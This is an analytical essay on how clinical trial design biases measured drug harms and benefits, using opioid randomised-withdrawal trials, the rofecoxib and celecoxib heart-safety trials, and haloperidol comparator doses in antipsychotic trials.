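People who take an opioid every day for weeks become physically dependent, meaning their bodies adapt to the drug and react when they stop taking it. The label lists anxiety, insomnia, nausea, vomiting, backache and joint pain among the withdrawal symptoms. In a randomised withdrawal trial, if patients switched to placebo get nausea from stopping the drug, it counts as an adverse event on placebo, which makes the drug look safer. In a trial of back pain, withdrawal backache also makes the drug look more effective.

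In the hydrocodone trial, the investigators recorded withdrawal as an adverse event in three or four of the 292 people on placebo, depending on the definition. But 58 of the 292 (20%) scored 10 or more on a withdrawal questionnaire during the first two weeks. The questionnaire probably also picked up complaints other than withdrawal, since 25% of the people already used to opioids had reached the same score while switching to hydrocodone. The count depended heavily on how staff asked, as it did for muscle pain in the statin trials.

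Withdrawal may have had a larger effect in a trial of oxymorphone, another strong opioid. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* (Nadeau, Wu and Lawhern, 2021) uses this trial as a typical example of the design. Of the 250 people who entered, 143 were randomised. Within three months, 10% of those on oxymorphone had stopped because of side effects, compared with 11% of those on placebo. An opioid would normally cause more side effects than a placebo. The rates were probably similar because the investigators had already removed the people whom oxymorphone made ill, and because some of the side effects on placebo were withdrawal symptoms. Each percentage represents only seven or eight people, though, so chance could also have hidden a modest difference.

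The placebo groups in these trials also took opioids. In the hydrocodone trial, people on placebo were still taking some hydrocodone for the first two weeks and could take extra oxycodone throughout. Only 17% of them took no oxycodone, compared with 22% of the hydrocodone group, and their average use was slightly higher, at a little less than one 5 mg tablet. The trial therefore compared people taking a lot of opioid with people taking a little, and any constipation or nausea caused by the smaller amount counted towards the placebo rate.

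Withdrawal probably does not explain the whole benefit. The gap in pain scores between the groups was widest by week 4 and lasted until week 12, while most withdrawal symptoms should fade within weeks of the last dose. But the gap was small, about half a point on the ten-point scale. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, 2026) raises another possible explanation, that opioids can make people more sensitive to pain. If this happened during the open-label phase, the placebo group would have entered the comparison with worse pain than they would have had without the drug.

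### Guessing who is on placebo

Every patient in the randomised phase has just taken the drug for weeks and knows how it feels. A patient whose constipation clears up, or who starts to sweat and sleep badly, can guess that the tablets have changed. Froentjes and colleagues doubt that investigators can prevent patients who have done well on an opioid from noticing when it is withdrawn.

The direction of the error is clearer for pain than for harm. People who think they have been taken off their painkiller may expect the pain to return, and they score it themselves. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis in which trials with poor or no blinding gave treatment effects 13% larger on average, with greater bias for subjective outcomes such as pain. It recommends asking participants at the end which treatment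 they think they had and why. Correct guesses based on side effects may point to a problem with the blinding, but those based on pain relief do not.

Patients' guesses about which treatment they are getting could raise or lower recorded harm. People who believe they are still on the opioid may report more of the symptoms they associate with it, as many people did on placebo in the SAMSON statin trial. They may also put up with symptoms to keep getting the drug, and so stay in the trial. People on placebo who notice that their side effects have gone may stop reporting minor complaints, or leave because they think they are getting nothing. In the hydrocodone trial, 15% of the placebo group left for lack of effect, compared with 5% of the hydrocodone group, but some of them would have left even without guessing.

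Nadeau and colleagues propose a version of the design that would help with both problems. Investigators would randomise people to stay on their dose or to reduce it slowly, by about 10% a month, using tablets that look the same. They would compare how long people in each group stayed in the trial. A slow reduction would cause fewer withdrawal symptoms and be harder to detect. The comparison would still leave out people who stopped during the open-label phase.

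### Comparisons with conventional trials

A conventional trial randomises people before they have taken the drug, so its results include everyone who reacts badly to it. *A Phase IIIb, Multicentre, Randomised, Parallel-Group, Placebo-Controlled, Double-Blind Study* reports a trial of this kind, which compared slow-release hydromorphone with placebo in people with arthritis of the hip or knee. Adverse events led 36 of 139 people (25.9%) on hydromorphone to drop out, compared with 7 of 149 (4.7%) on placebo. The risk difference was 21 percentage points, compared with 3 in the randomised phase of the hydrocodone trial, and the relative risk was 5.5, compared with 2.

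The drugs, patients and doses differed, so the design does not account for the whole gap. Even the corrected figure of 14% for hydrocodone is well below 25.9%. Careful dosing may explain some of the remaining difference. Moore and McQuay found somewhat lower rates of adverse events in kinds of pain where more trials had adjusted the dose to the patient, as the open-label phase also does. If careful dosing did lower the rate here, that part of the reduction is a real benefit that doctors could copy.

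There is little direct evidence on harm across many trials. *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials* (Lehert, 2026) cites a review of opioid trials by Furlan that found no apparent bias in estimates of benefit but a possible underestimate of adverse effects. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life* (Kraft, Backmund and colleagues, 2023) rated trials with this kind of selection as at high risk of bias because they may overstate benefit or understate adverse events.

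There is more evidence on benefit, but it is conflicting. Froentjes and colleagues reviewed trials of opioids for back pain and osteoarthritis, excluding randomised withdrawal trials from their main analysis. They later compared those trials with conventional ones, using only trials of 12 weeks or longer. In conventional trials, people on opioids were about as likely as controls to get meaningful pain relief (relative risk 0.91, 95% interval 0.73 to 1.14). In randomised withdrawal trials, they were more likely to get it (1.29, 1.22 to 1.37).

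Both results could be correct, because the two kinds of trial measure different things. Froentjes and colleagues counted people who dropped out as having had no relief. If the hydrocodone trial had counted all 905 starters this way, about 42% would have had meaningful relief on the drug, rather than 65%. The drug would then show no benefit if 42% of a conventional placebo group also improved. In the trial's own placebo group 53% improved, although these patients had already done well on the drug. The review's comparison is weakened because Froentjes and colleagues added it after planning the review, and because the results of the conventional trials varied a great deal.

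Kraft and colleagues pooled trials of opioids and quality of life and found that design had a much smaller effect. Leaving out the trials whose design favoured the drug reduced the gain in physical health from 1.82 points to 1.75 on a standard questionnaire. Both gains are too small to matter to patients. The gain in mental health fell from 0.65 points to 0.07, but even the larger gain was not statistically significant.

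Lehert compared 36 randomised withdrawal trials, 22 of them in pain. He tested whether the drug's advantage over placebo depended on how much people improved in the open-label phase, or on the share of them who were then randomised. Neither had a significant effect, and he concluded that the design does not bias the treatment effect.

That conclusion is too strong. The comparison included no conventional trials, so it could not detect a bias common to all trials of this kind. The interval for the effect of the share randomised is also very wide. Within it, randomising 70% of starters instead of 50% could shift the drug's advantage by up to about 0.4 standard units in one direction or 1.1 in the other. The average advantage was about 2. (The published estimate is near one end of the interval instead of in the middle, apparently because of a sign error, but the interval itself seems usable.)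 The analysis also did not cover adverse events, which Lehert himself describes as a weakness of the design.

### The case for the design, and the FDA's position

Nadeau and colleagues, one of whom is a patient advocate, defend randomised withdrawal as the closest match to good practice. A doctor prescribing an opioid adjusts the dose, stops the drug if it fails or makes the patient ill, and continues it only in patients who do well. The dose people need varies about thirteenfold in these trials, so a conventional trial with a fixed or modest dose will give many people the wrong amount. When the pain is severe, many people also drop out of the placebo group in conventional trials, so investigators have to guess the missing scores or recruit people with milder pain, who have less to gain from an opioid.

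The design also puts fewer people on placebo. In the hydrocodone trial, 32% of those who entered were assigned to placebo, compared with half in a conventional trial with two equal groups, and those 32% could leave and return to their usual medicines. Trials of this design can still give an unfavourable result. In a similar trial of a twice-daily hydrocodone tablet, which randomised 294 people, average pain scores did not differ significantly between the drug and placebo.

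These are good reasons to use the design to find out whether an opioid works in people who tolerate it. They do less to justify its harm rates, because doctors need to know how many patients will have to stop taking the drug. The share who reach a stable dose also depends on the rules of the study. *12-Month safety and effectiveness of once-daily hydrocodone* studied the same drug without a placebo group and let people keep taking other pain treatments. In that study, 728 of 922 people (79%) reached a stable dose, compared with the 65% who completed the open-label phase of the back-pain trial.

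According to Lehert, the FDA officially endorsed the design for drug approval in 2012 but gave no specific guidelines for it. Hysingla's label gives the open-label rates next to the randomised ones, so a careful reader can see the difference. But its only caution about them is a general statement that trial rates "may not reflect the rates observed in practice". The label for sacubitril/valsartan warns specifically that the run-in lowered the recorded rates.

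The FDA has also required opioid makers to study long-term use in a randomised trial, partly to find out whether opioids make people more sensitive to pain. The design its outside advisers discussed in April 2023 was again a randomised withdrawal, with a much longer open-label phase. Such a trial could show whether the benefit lasts in people who have done well for months, but it would have no control group for harms that occurred during those months.

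The December 2025 label changes concerned who should take Hysingla and what doctors should tell them. The drug was previously approved for pain severe enough to need daily, long-term opioid treatment when other options were inadequate. It is now approved for severe and persistent pain that other options, including short-acting opioids, cannot adequately treat. The label also states that addiction, overdose and death can occur at any dose or duration and that the risk persists throughout treatment.

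### Addiction and overdose

Randomised withdrawal is especially poor at measuring lasting harm. Switching patients to placebo does not undo an addiction that began in the open-label phase. Such cases would appear equally in both randomised groups, so the risk difference would be zero even if the drug had caused all of them.

The trials are also too small and short to measure overdose risk. In the hydrocodone trial, 296 people took the drug for up to 12 weeks after randomisation, about 68 person-years in all. The label reports a study of 220,249 patients who had begun long-term opioid use, in which between 1.5% and 4% had an overdose within five years. At that rate, roughly 0.3% to 0.8% a year, we would expect at most about 0.5 overdoses in the randomised hydrocodone group. Across all the chronic-pain trials of Hysingla, only 364 people took it for a full year.

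The entry rules and the selection before randomisation also tend to remove people at higher risk of addiction. According to the label, mental illness and a history of substance abuse both raise that risk. The long-acting oxycodone trial excluded anyone with documented drug or alcohol abuse in the previous two years. The hydrocodone trial excluded people with significant psychiatric illness, and those who reached randomisation had less depression and anxiety than those who did not.

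Researchers therefore have to follow patients in ordinary care. The label describes one such study, of two groups (978 and 1,244 people) who had started long-term opioid treatment. Over 12 months, about 1% to 6% newly met the criteria for addiction, about 9% for abuse and 22% for misuse. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many of these cases the prescribed drug caused.

Differing definitions of misuse and addiction add to the uncertainty. Nadeau and colleagues put the prevalence of addiction from prescribed opioids at under 3%, and cite a review in which published estimates of misuse ranged from 0.08% to 81%. Misuse can mean taking an extra tablet on a bad day. They also argue that what looks like craving may be a response to badly controlled pain.

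These follow-up studies also filtered their patients. To enter the overdose study, patients needed prescriptions covering at least 70 days of the previous three months, and the researchers excluded anyone who had overdosed in the previous nine months. The study would not have counted someone who overdosed in the first weeks of treatment, when the risk of dangerously slowed breathing is greatest, according to the label. The study also lost about 80% of its patients to follow-up. According to the label, this may have biased the estimates.

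## Rofecoxib and celecoxib: the choice of comparison drug, dose and patients

The hydrocodone trial had a placebo group, although everyone in it had taken the drug first. Long arthritis trials usually have no placebo group, because people with painful joints can't reasonably go without treatment for a year or more. Investigators instead compare the new drug with an older painkiller, so the harm they record depends on which painkiller they choose, how much of it they give and which patients they admit. These choices mattered a great deal in the safety trials of rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, and celecoxib, which Pfizer sells as Celebrex.

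Rofecoxib and celecoxib are NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs block an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, which has two main forms. COX-1 helps to protect the stomach lining and makes thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump into clots. COX-2 drives pain and inflammation and is the main source of prostacyclin, which stops platelets clumping and widens blood vessels. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Companies developed rofecoxib and celecoxib to block COX-2 without harming the stomach. However, a drug that reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane might make clots more likely.

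### VIGOR: rofecoxib against naproxen

Merck sponsored the VIGOR trial to find out whether rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and bleeds than an older NSAID. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that investigators in 22 countries randomised 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The naproxen dose was standard, but the rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum that the FDA had approved for long-term use.

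The investigators excluded anyone who needed aspirin or had blood in their stools, and anyone who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year or a stroke in the past two. Leaving out aspirin users made sense in a trial about ulcers, because aspirin blocks COX-1 too and would have made the difference between the drugs harder to detect. But the exclusion also left participants without aspirin's protection against clots.

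| | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction | 56 | 121 | 0.5 |
| Complicated cases of these | 16 | 37 | 0.4 |
| Heart attacks, as first published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Heart attacks, corrected | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |

Rofecoxib and naproxen controlled the arthritis equally well, and the difference in stomach harm was clear. The corrected figures show that rofecoxib patients had 21 fewer complicated stomach events and 16 more heart attacks than naproxen patients.

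In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that the VIGOR article published in their journal had left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. According to an internal memorandum, at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The omission was a fault in reporting rather than trial design, but it also affected the argument about which patients were at risk.

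The 2000 article reported that 4% of participants met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin, because they already had heart or artery disease, but were not taking it. This group had 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant, so a reader could conclude that the problem mostly affected people who should have been on aspirin. All three missing heart attacks were in people who did not meet the criteria. Including them raised the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.0 (95% interval 0.91 to 12.78). Curfman and colleagues called the original distinction between the two groups misleading.

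Absolute risk did depend heavily on the patient. Among people who should have been on aspirin, eight had heart attacks in 105 person-years on rofecoxib, a rate of 7.6 per 100 person-years. The rate among the others was about 0.5. If a fifth of the participants had come from the high-risk group and the rates had stayed the same, the overall rate on rofecoxib would have been about 1.9 instead of 0.7. This estimate is very rough because the high-risk rate is based on only eight heart attacks. Many such patients would take aspirin in ordinary care.

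### The naproxen explanation

Merck argued that the rofecoxib group had a normal number of heart attacks and that the naproxen group had unusually few because naproxen prevented them. The BMJ's *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib* reports the company's claim that VIGOR exaggerated rofecoxib's risk because naproxen thins the blood much as aspirin does. According to the advocacy newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, Merck told the FDA's advisers in February 2001 that this effect explained the entire difference between the groups.

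The idea was plausible. According to the VIGOR article, the investigators expected a possible difference of this kind before they saw the results, because naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets and rofecoxib does not. They had independent committees check heart and stroke events for a later pooled analysis, although the trial's design did not specify a separate analysis of them.

VIGOR could not settle the question without a placebo group. Let R, N and P be the heart attack rates on rofecoxib, naproxen and placebo. Then:

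R/N = (R/P) ÷ (N/P)

The trial measured only R/N, which was 5. Many pairs of values on the right-hand side give that answer.

| Assumption | Rofecoxib against placebo (R/P) | Naproxen against placebo (N/P) |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen has no effect on the heart | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Naproxen prevents 44% of heart attacks | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Rofecoxib has no effect on the heart | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Aspirin prevented 44% of heart attacks in the American doctors' trial. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% to explain the whole gap. That 80% is uncertain, though, because the interval for R/N ran from 1.7 to 20. At the lower end, naproxen would need to prevent only about 40%.

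VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues (2001) compared its heart attack rate with the rate among people on placebo in four trials of aspirin for prevention. This comparison was not randomised, and the people on placebo were not selected for having rheumatoid arthritis, so their background risk may have differed. The same analysis found a relative risk of 2.38 for rofecoxib compared with naproxen for a wider set of events that included strokes and unstable angina. The BMJ reports that the researchers thought rofecoxib might promote clotting and urged further study.

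Merck's best evidence came from its other trials. A pooled analysis of 23 of them, with more than 28,000 patients, found no significant increase in heart risk with rofecoxib compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. This is what one would expect if naproxen protected the heart. But the trials covered only a little over 14,000 patient-years, or about six months per person, so they could have missed a harm that takes longer to appear.

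The FDA accused Merck of promoting rofecoxib to doctors with a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, in a letter quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001). The heart attack findings reached the drug's label in April 2002, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, nearly two years after Merck had submitted the trial.

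### APPROVe: rofecoxib against placebo

The placebo comparison came from a trial that Merck ran to find out whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. It recruited people who had had polyps removed and did not expect to need long-term NSAIDs. Because they had no chronic pain to treat, investigators could ethically give half of them placebo for three years.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 people, 1,287 on rofecoxib and 1,299 on placebo. The dose was 25 mg a day, the approved long-term maximum and half the dose in VIGOR. A six-week placebo run-in removed people who took less than 80% of their tablets, which would tend to make any harm from the drug easier to see. Investigators again excluded people with a recent heart attack or stroke. They also excluded aspirin users at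 first, but dropped that rule once the VIGOR results were available, and aspirin users then made up about a sixth of participants.

Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a confirmed clotting event (mainly heart attacks and strokes), compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group. Rofecoxib also raised blood pressure, and 17 people on the drug had heart failure or fluid on the lungs, compared with 4 on placebo.

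The investigators stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its safety board. Merck withdrew rofecoxib from sale at the same time. The drug had earned $2.5 billion the year before, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck's chief executive said the company could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but that patients had other treatments available.

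Bresalier and colleagues reported that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months (22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo) and that the difference appeared afterwards (24 and 6). This would explain why shorter trials had found nothing. But the investigators chose the split after seeing the data, and the early figures are compatible with a doubling of the risk as well as no effect. MDedge's *Merck trial confirms Vioxx's CV toxicity* notes that critics had faulted the trial's statistical analysis. It also reports that by the end of a longer follow-up, which continued for at least a year after people stopped taking their tablets, there had been 76 clotting events in the rofecoxib group and 46 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.7.

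APPROVe therefore showed that naproxen did not account for all of the excess in VIGOR, though it may have accounted for part of it. In APPROVe the heart attack rate was about 2.5 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo. If the 50 mg dose in VIGOR had the same effect as the 25 mg dose in APPROVe, naproxen would have had to halve the rate to produce the fivefold gap in VIGOR. If 50 mg was more dangerous, as some of the observational studies that Bresalier and colleagues cite suggest, naproxen may have protected the heart only a little or not at all. The gap also opened earlier in VIGOR, within about nine months compared with 18 months in APPROVe, which suggests that the higher dose, naproxen or chance played a part.

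### How the design of VIGOR affected the two harms

Merck chose a demanding dose for its own drug, twice the approved maximum. The trial found few ulcers at that dose, which gave good grounds to expect few at the normal dose. But the high dose probably also raised the number of heart attacks.

The comparator also affected the two harm comparisons in opposite directions. Naproxen at 1,000 mg a day causes ulcers, which made rofecoxib look safer for the stomach. If naproxen also prevents clots, it made rofecoxib look worse for the heart than a placebo would have. Excluding aspirin users probably had the same two effects, since aspirin would have added ulcers to both groups and reduced the number of clots. VIGOR is therefore hard to describe as simply favourable or unfavourable to its sponsor. A doctor could accept the stomach result as reported, but needed another trial to interpret the heart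 result.

### PRECISION: celecoxib against ibuprofen and naproxen

After rofecoxib was withdrawn, the FDA allowed Pfizer to keep selling celecoxib on condition that it ran a heart safety trial. *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, 2016) reported the results of that trial, called PRECISION. Pfizer paid for the trial and helped design it, but academic researchers at the Cleveland Clinic analysed the data.

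The investigators randomised 24,081 people with arthritis who needed an NSAID every day. Ninety per cent had osteoarthritis and the rest had rheumatoid arthritis. VIGOR had excluded many people at risk of heart disease, whereas PRECISION admitted only people who had heart disease or were at increased risk. Choosing these patients should make harm to the heart easier to detect, although the event rate was lower than the investigators had expected. Everyone also received esomeprazole, a drug that protects the stomach, which would tend to reduce any stomach advantage of celecoxib.

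| | Celecoxib | Ibuprofen | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dose per day | 200 mg | 1,800 mg | 750 mg |
| Highest dose allowed per day | 200 mg (osteoarthritis), 400 mg (rheumatoid) | 2,400 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Average dose taken per day | 209 mg | 2,045 mg | 852 mg |
| Fall in pain score (0 to 100 scale) | 9.3 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| Heart death, heart attack or stroke | 188 (2.3%) | 218 (2.7%) | 201 (2.5%) |
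| Serious stomach or bowel events | 86 (1.1%) | 130 (1.6%) | 119 (1.5%) |
| Serious kidney events | 57 (0.7%) | 92 (1.1%) | 71 (0.9%) |

The trial tested whether celecoxib was non-inferior to naproxen and ibuprofen, meaning at most slightly worse for the heart. Non-inferiority required a hazard ratio of no more than 1.12 among everyone randomised, with an upper confidence limit of no more than 1.33. Celecoxib met both limits, with hazard ratios of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.13) against naproxen and 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) against ibuprofen.

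During the trial, 68.8% of participants stopped taking their assigned drug, although the investigators had planned for 40%. On average, participants took the drug for 20 months and were followed for 34. Time off the drug makes the groups more alike, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose celecoxib raised the event rate by 30% while people took it and had no effect afterwards. Because people were on treatment for about 60% of the time, the trial would record a rise of only about 18%. By the same reasoning, the upper limit of 1.13 against naproxen corresponds to about 1.2 during treatment.

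The investigators had foreseen this, so they also ran a second analysis that counted only events during treatment or within 30 days of stopping. It gave a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) against naproxen. They had raised the limit for this analysis from 1.33 to 1.40 when events came in too slowly, but celecoxib would have passed under the original limit. The second analysis has its own weakness, because people who feel unwell may stop their tablets before an event occurs. More than a quarter of participants also left follow-up altogether. Nissen accepts that people stopping treatment could have biased the results and that the losses make them hard to interpret.

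Celecoxib's stomach advantage over naproxen was less clear than it looks in the table. Most of it came from iron-deficiency anaemia caused by bleeding in the gut, with 33 cases on celecoxib and 69 on naproxen. Clinically significant stomach and bowel events were almost equally common, with 55 on celecoxib and 56 on naproxen. However, 27 of these events on celecoxib and 52 on naproxen happened during treatment, so celecoxib probably does harm the stomach less than naproxen while people take it.

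### Whether the doses were comparable

Critics of the trial complained that the permitted doses were "not truly equivalent", according to the Arthritis Foundation's *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Softening “Celebrex” Safety Labeling*. They argued that celecoxib looked safer than it would have at equivalent doses, because heart risk rises with dose and celecoxib patients took a moderate dose while patients on the comparison drugs took nearly full doses.

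Celecoxib patients took a low dose. The FDA's *CDER Statement* (2018) describes 100 mg twice a day as the lowest approved dose. But regulators did not allow more than that for osteoarthritis, so most of the celecoxib group was already taking the maximum for its condition. MDedge's *PRECISION exonerates celecoxib* quotes Nissen explaining that patients with unrelieved pain could raise their dose up to the limit set by local regulators.

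The claim about the other two drugs is roughly right. The average doses of ibuprofen and naproxen were both 85% of the protocol's maximum. The FDA calls these doses moderate, and Nissen answered the objection by pointing out that they too were below the maximum.

The cap on celecoxib almost certainly lowered the dose that people took. In the ibuprofen and naproxen groups, the average dose rose about 40% of the way from the starting dose to the maximum. In the celecoxib group, only the 10% who had rheumatoid arthritis could increase their dose, and the group's average of 209 mg implies that their doses rose about 45% of the way. If people with osteoarthritis had been able to do the same, the group's average would have been about 280 or 290 mg. These estimates assume that nobody's average fell below the starting dose. The similarity of the two percentages suggests that patients on celecoxib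 wanted a higher dose about as often as the others did.

There is fair evidence that heart risk rises with dose, and the FDA takes this to be true of all NSAIDs. In a polyp-prevention trial of celecoxib summarised by NEJM Clinician, 7 of 679 people on placebo (1%) had a heart death, heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 16 of 685 (2.3%) on 200 mg twice a day, double the usual dose in PRECISION. The relative risk was 2.3, but there were so few events that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.5. Nissen mentions three earlier trials at higher doses, of which only one found a significant increase in risk, at 800 mg a day, which is above the approved range. Nissen concedes that the dose cap in PRECISION "may have provided a potential safety advantage for celecoxib".

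All of this would matter less if the lower dose of celecoxib worked as well as the higher doses of the other drugs. Two doses can reasonably be called comparable if they relieve the symptom equally and fall at a similar point in each drug's approved range for the condition. When these two criteria disagree, the reader has to ask which decision the trial is meant to inform.

The first test alone can miss an excessive dose. In VIGOR, patients rated their arthritis the same on both drugs, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.03), even though the rofecoxib dose was double the approved maximum. Pain relief may level off as the dose rises while harm keeps increasing, in which case many doses will look equally effective. The second test would have detected the excessive dose in VIGOR, and it should also detect one when companies compare a new antipsychotic with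 a high dose of haloperidol.

PRECISION passes the first test fairly well. Pain fell by 0.2 points less on celecoxib than on ibuprofen and by 0.9 points less than on naproxen. The second difference was statistically significant, but the investigators treat only differences above 13.7 points as meaningful to patients. However, pain fell by only about 10 points in each group, and there was no placebo group to show how much of that the drugs had caused. Participants had been taking NSAIDs for at least six months before they joined. The trial cannot show whether a lower dose of ibuprofen or naproxen would have relieved pain just as well with less harm.

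The result of the second test depends on which maximum dose is used. The average celecoxib dose was about half the 400 mg maximum allowed in rheumatoid arthritis, compared with 85% of the maximum for the other drugs. But it was about 95% of the maximum allowed for each patient's condition.

The comparison was therefore fair for someone with osteoarthritis choosing between approved doses, and if anything, celecoxib patients had less room to adjust their dose. The objection is much stronger for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 813 of these patients took celecoxib in the trial, and many never reached the higher dose.

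### Aspirin and the FDA's conclusion

Aspirin also complicates PRECISION. About 46% of participants took low-dose aspirin, and ibuprofen and naproxen may interfere with its effect on platelets. RheumNow's *FDA advisors weigh COX-2 inhibitor safety* explains that celecoxib acts so weakly on COX-1 that aspirin still works fully alongside it. If ibuprofen and naproxen do interfere, some of the heart events in the comparison groups came from blocked aspirin. That is a disadvantage of those drugs for people who also take aspirin, but not for people who don't. The investigators balanced the groups for aspirin use and found no sign that it changed the results, but they had not designed the trial to test this.

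Widespread aspirin use could also hide any protection from naproxen itself. The investigators concluded that PRECISION did not support the common belief that naproxen is better for the heart than other NSAIDs. Their conclusion seems right for the combined outcome but less certain for heart attacks alone, the outcome at issue in VIGOR. Nonfatal heart attacks were least common on naproxen (66, compared with 76 on celecoxib and 92 on ibuprofen), and the difference from ibuprofen was barely statistically significant.

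In April 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether PRECISION had shown that celecoxib was comparable to naproxen and ibuprofen for heart safety. They voted 15 to 5 that it had, with one abstention (Pink Sheet, 2018). The vote overstates how convinced many of them were. Pink Sheet's *OTC Naproxen Labeling* (2018) reports that many panel members said the trial had not changed their thinking about celecoxib's heart safety. The advisers also wanted to know more about why so many people had dropped out.

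The FDA added the results to celecoxib's label that June. It had concluded in 2005 that both the COX-2 drugs and the older NSAIDs raise the risk of clots, so being no worse than ibuprofen or naproxen does not make celecoxib safe for the heart. PRECISION had no placebo group, so it could not measure how much celecoxib raises that risk. The FDA also limited the finding to 100 mg twice a day, because too few patients had taken higher doses for it to judge them.

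## Newer antipsychotics: comparison with high doses of haloperidol

Critics of PRECISION objected to a low dose of the sponsor's own drug, but in trials of newer antipsychotics the worry was that investigators gave too much of the older drug, haloperidol. Antipsychotics reduce the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia. Haloperidol, which doctors have prescribed widely since the 1970s, does this well but often disturbs patients' movement. From the late 1980s investigators compared it with newer drugs, including risperidone, olanzapine and quetiapine, and found that the newer drugs caused fewer movement problems. By the early 2000s the newer drugs had about 90% of the American market, though there was already dispute over how much of their advantage over haloperidol came from the dose of haloperidol used.

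### Why movement effects rise with the dose

Haloperidol blocks D2 receptors, the sites on brain cells where the chemical messenger dopamine acts. This calms psychosis, but dopamine also helps to control movement. Blocking too many of these receptors can make people stiff, slow and shaky, as in Parkinson's disease, or too restless to sit still. Some develop tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements (often of the face) that may persist after they stop the drug.

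Brain scans can measure the share of D2 receptors that a drug occupies. Older antipsychotics seem to need about 60% occupancy to work, and movement effects become much more common above about 80%. Small doses of haloperidol are enough to reach that range. In *High levels of dopamine D2 receptor occupancy with low-dose haloperidol treatment*, seven people with schizophrenia took 2 mg a day for two weeks, and the drug occupied between 53% and 74% of their D2 receptors. Five improved substantially and none had important side effects.

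A simple model of binding shows what happens at higher doses:

Occupancy = dose ÷ (dose + K)

K is the dose that occupies half the receptors. If 2 mg occupies 64%, roughly the middle of the range in the seven patients, K is about 1.1 mg. Occupancy then reaches 80% at about 4.5 mg, 90% at 10 mg and 95% at 20 mg. These figures are rough because they rest on seven people and assume that the amount of drug in the brain is proportional to the dose. The dose needed for 80% occupancy is between about 3 and 7 mg if K is calculated from the patients with the highest and lowest occupancy instead.

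If that is right, the benefit of haloperidol should level off at a low dose, and it does. *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia* analysed a trial comparing 4, 8 and 16 mg of haloperidol, and estimated that 6 to 7 mg a day gave 95% of the maximum benefit. A 2026 analysis, *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, put the plateau for hallucinations and delusions at about 10 mg. Using only trials designed to compare doses lowered its estimate of the best dose to about 7.5 mg. The excluded trials almost always used 10 mg or more.

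The same analysis found that high doses of haloperidol worked less well against negative symptoms, such as lack of emotion and interest. One likely reason is that the drug's side effects can leave a patient stiff, slow and expressionless, which can look like being withdrawn. An excessive dose of haloperidol can therefore make a newer drug look more effective as well as easier to tolerate.

### The doses in the trials

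Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006), in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared the haloperidol doses in 51 trials of newer antipsychotics with official recommendations. The US label recommended 1 to 6 mg a day for moderate symptoms and 6 to 15 mg for severe ones. British guidance recommended 3 to 9 mg to start with and 6 to 15 mg for severe illness. Of the 49 trials that reported the dose patients took, 46 had an average above 6 mg, including 17 above 15 mg.

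| Newer drug | Average haloperidol dose across trials (mg a day) | Lowest and highest trial average |
|---|---|---|
| Amisulpride | 17.9 | 14.6 to 28 |
| Risperidone | 11.9 | 5.0 to 20 |
| Olanzapine | 12.0 | 2.5 to 17.6 |
| Quetiapine | 11.6 | 6.7 to 20 |
| Sertindole | 10.0 | 10 |
| Ziprasidone | 9.2 | 8.6 to 15 |
| Aripiprazole | 10.0 | 10 |

Haloperidol causes more movement side effects at doses this high, so any newer drug tested against it would seem to cause relatively few, whatever its own rate.

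Hugenholtz and colleagues did not record who paid for each trial, so we can't tell from their figures whether companies chose higher doses than other sponsors did. Investigators also had some justification for high doses, since audits sometimes find that psychiatrists prescribe more than the recommended dose, and British guidance allowed up to 30 mg in treatment-resistant schizophrenia. In six trials whose protocols let doctors go as low as 2 mg, the average dose ranged from 4.6 to 18 mg, so some doctors evidently chose high doses. The average dose across all trials fell from 18.8 mg in 1988–1994 to 11.5 mg in 2000–2004.

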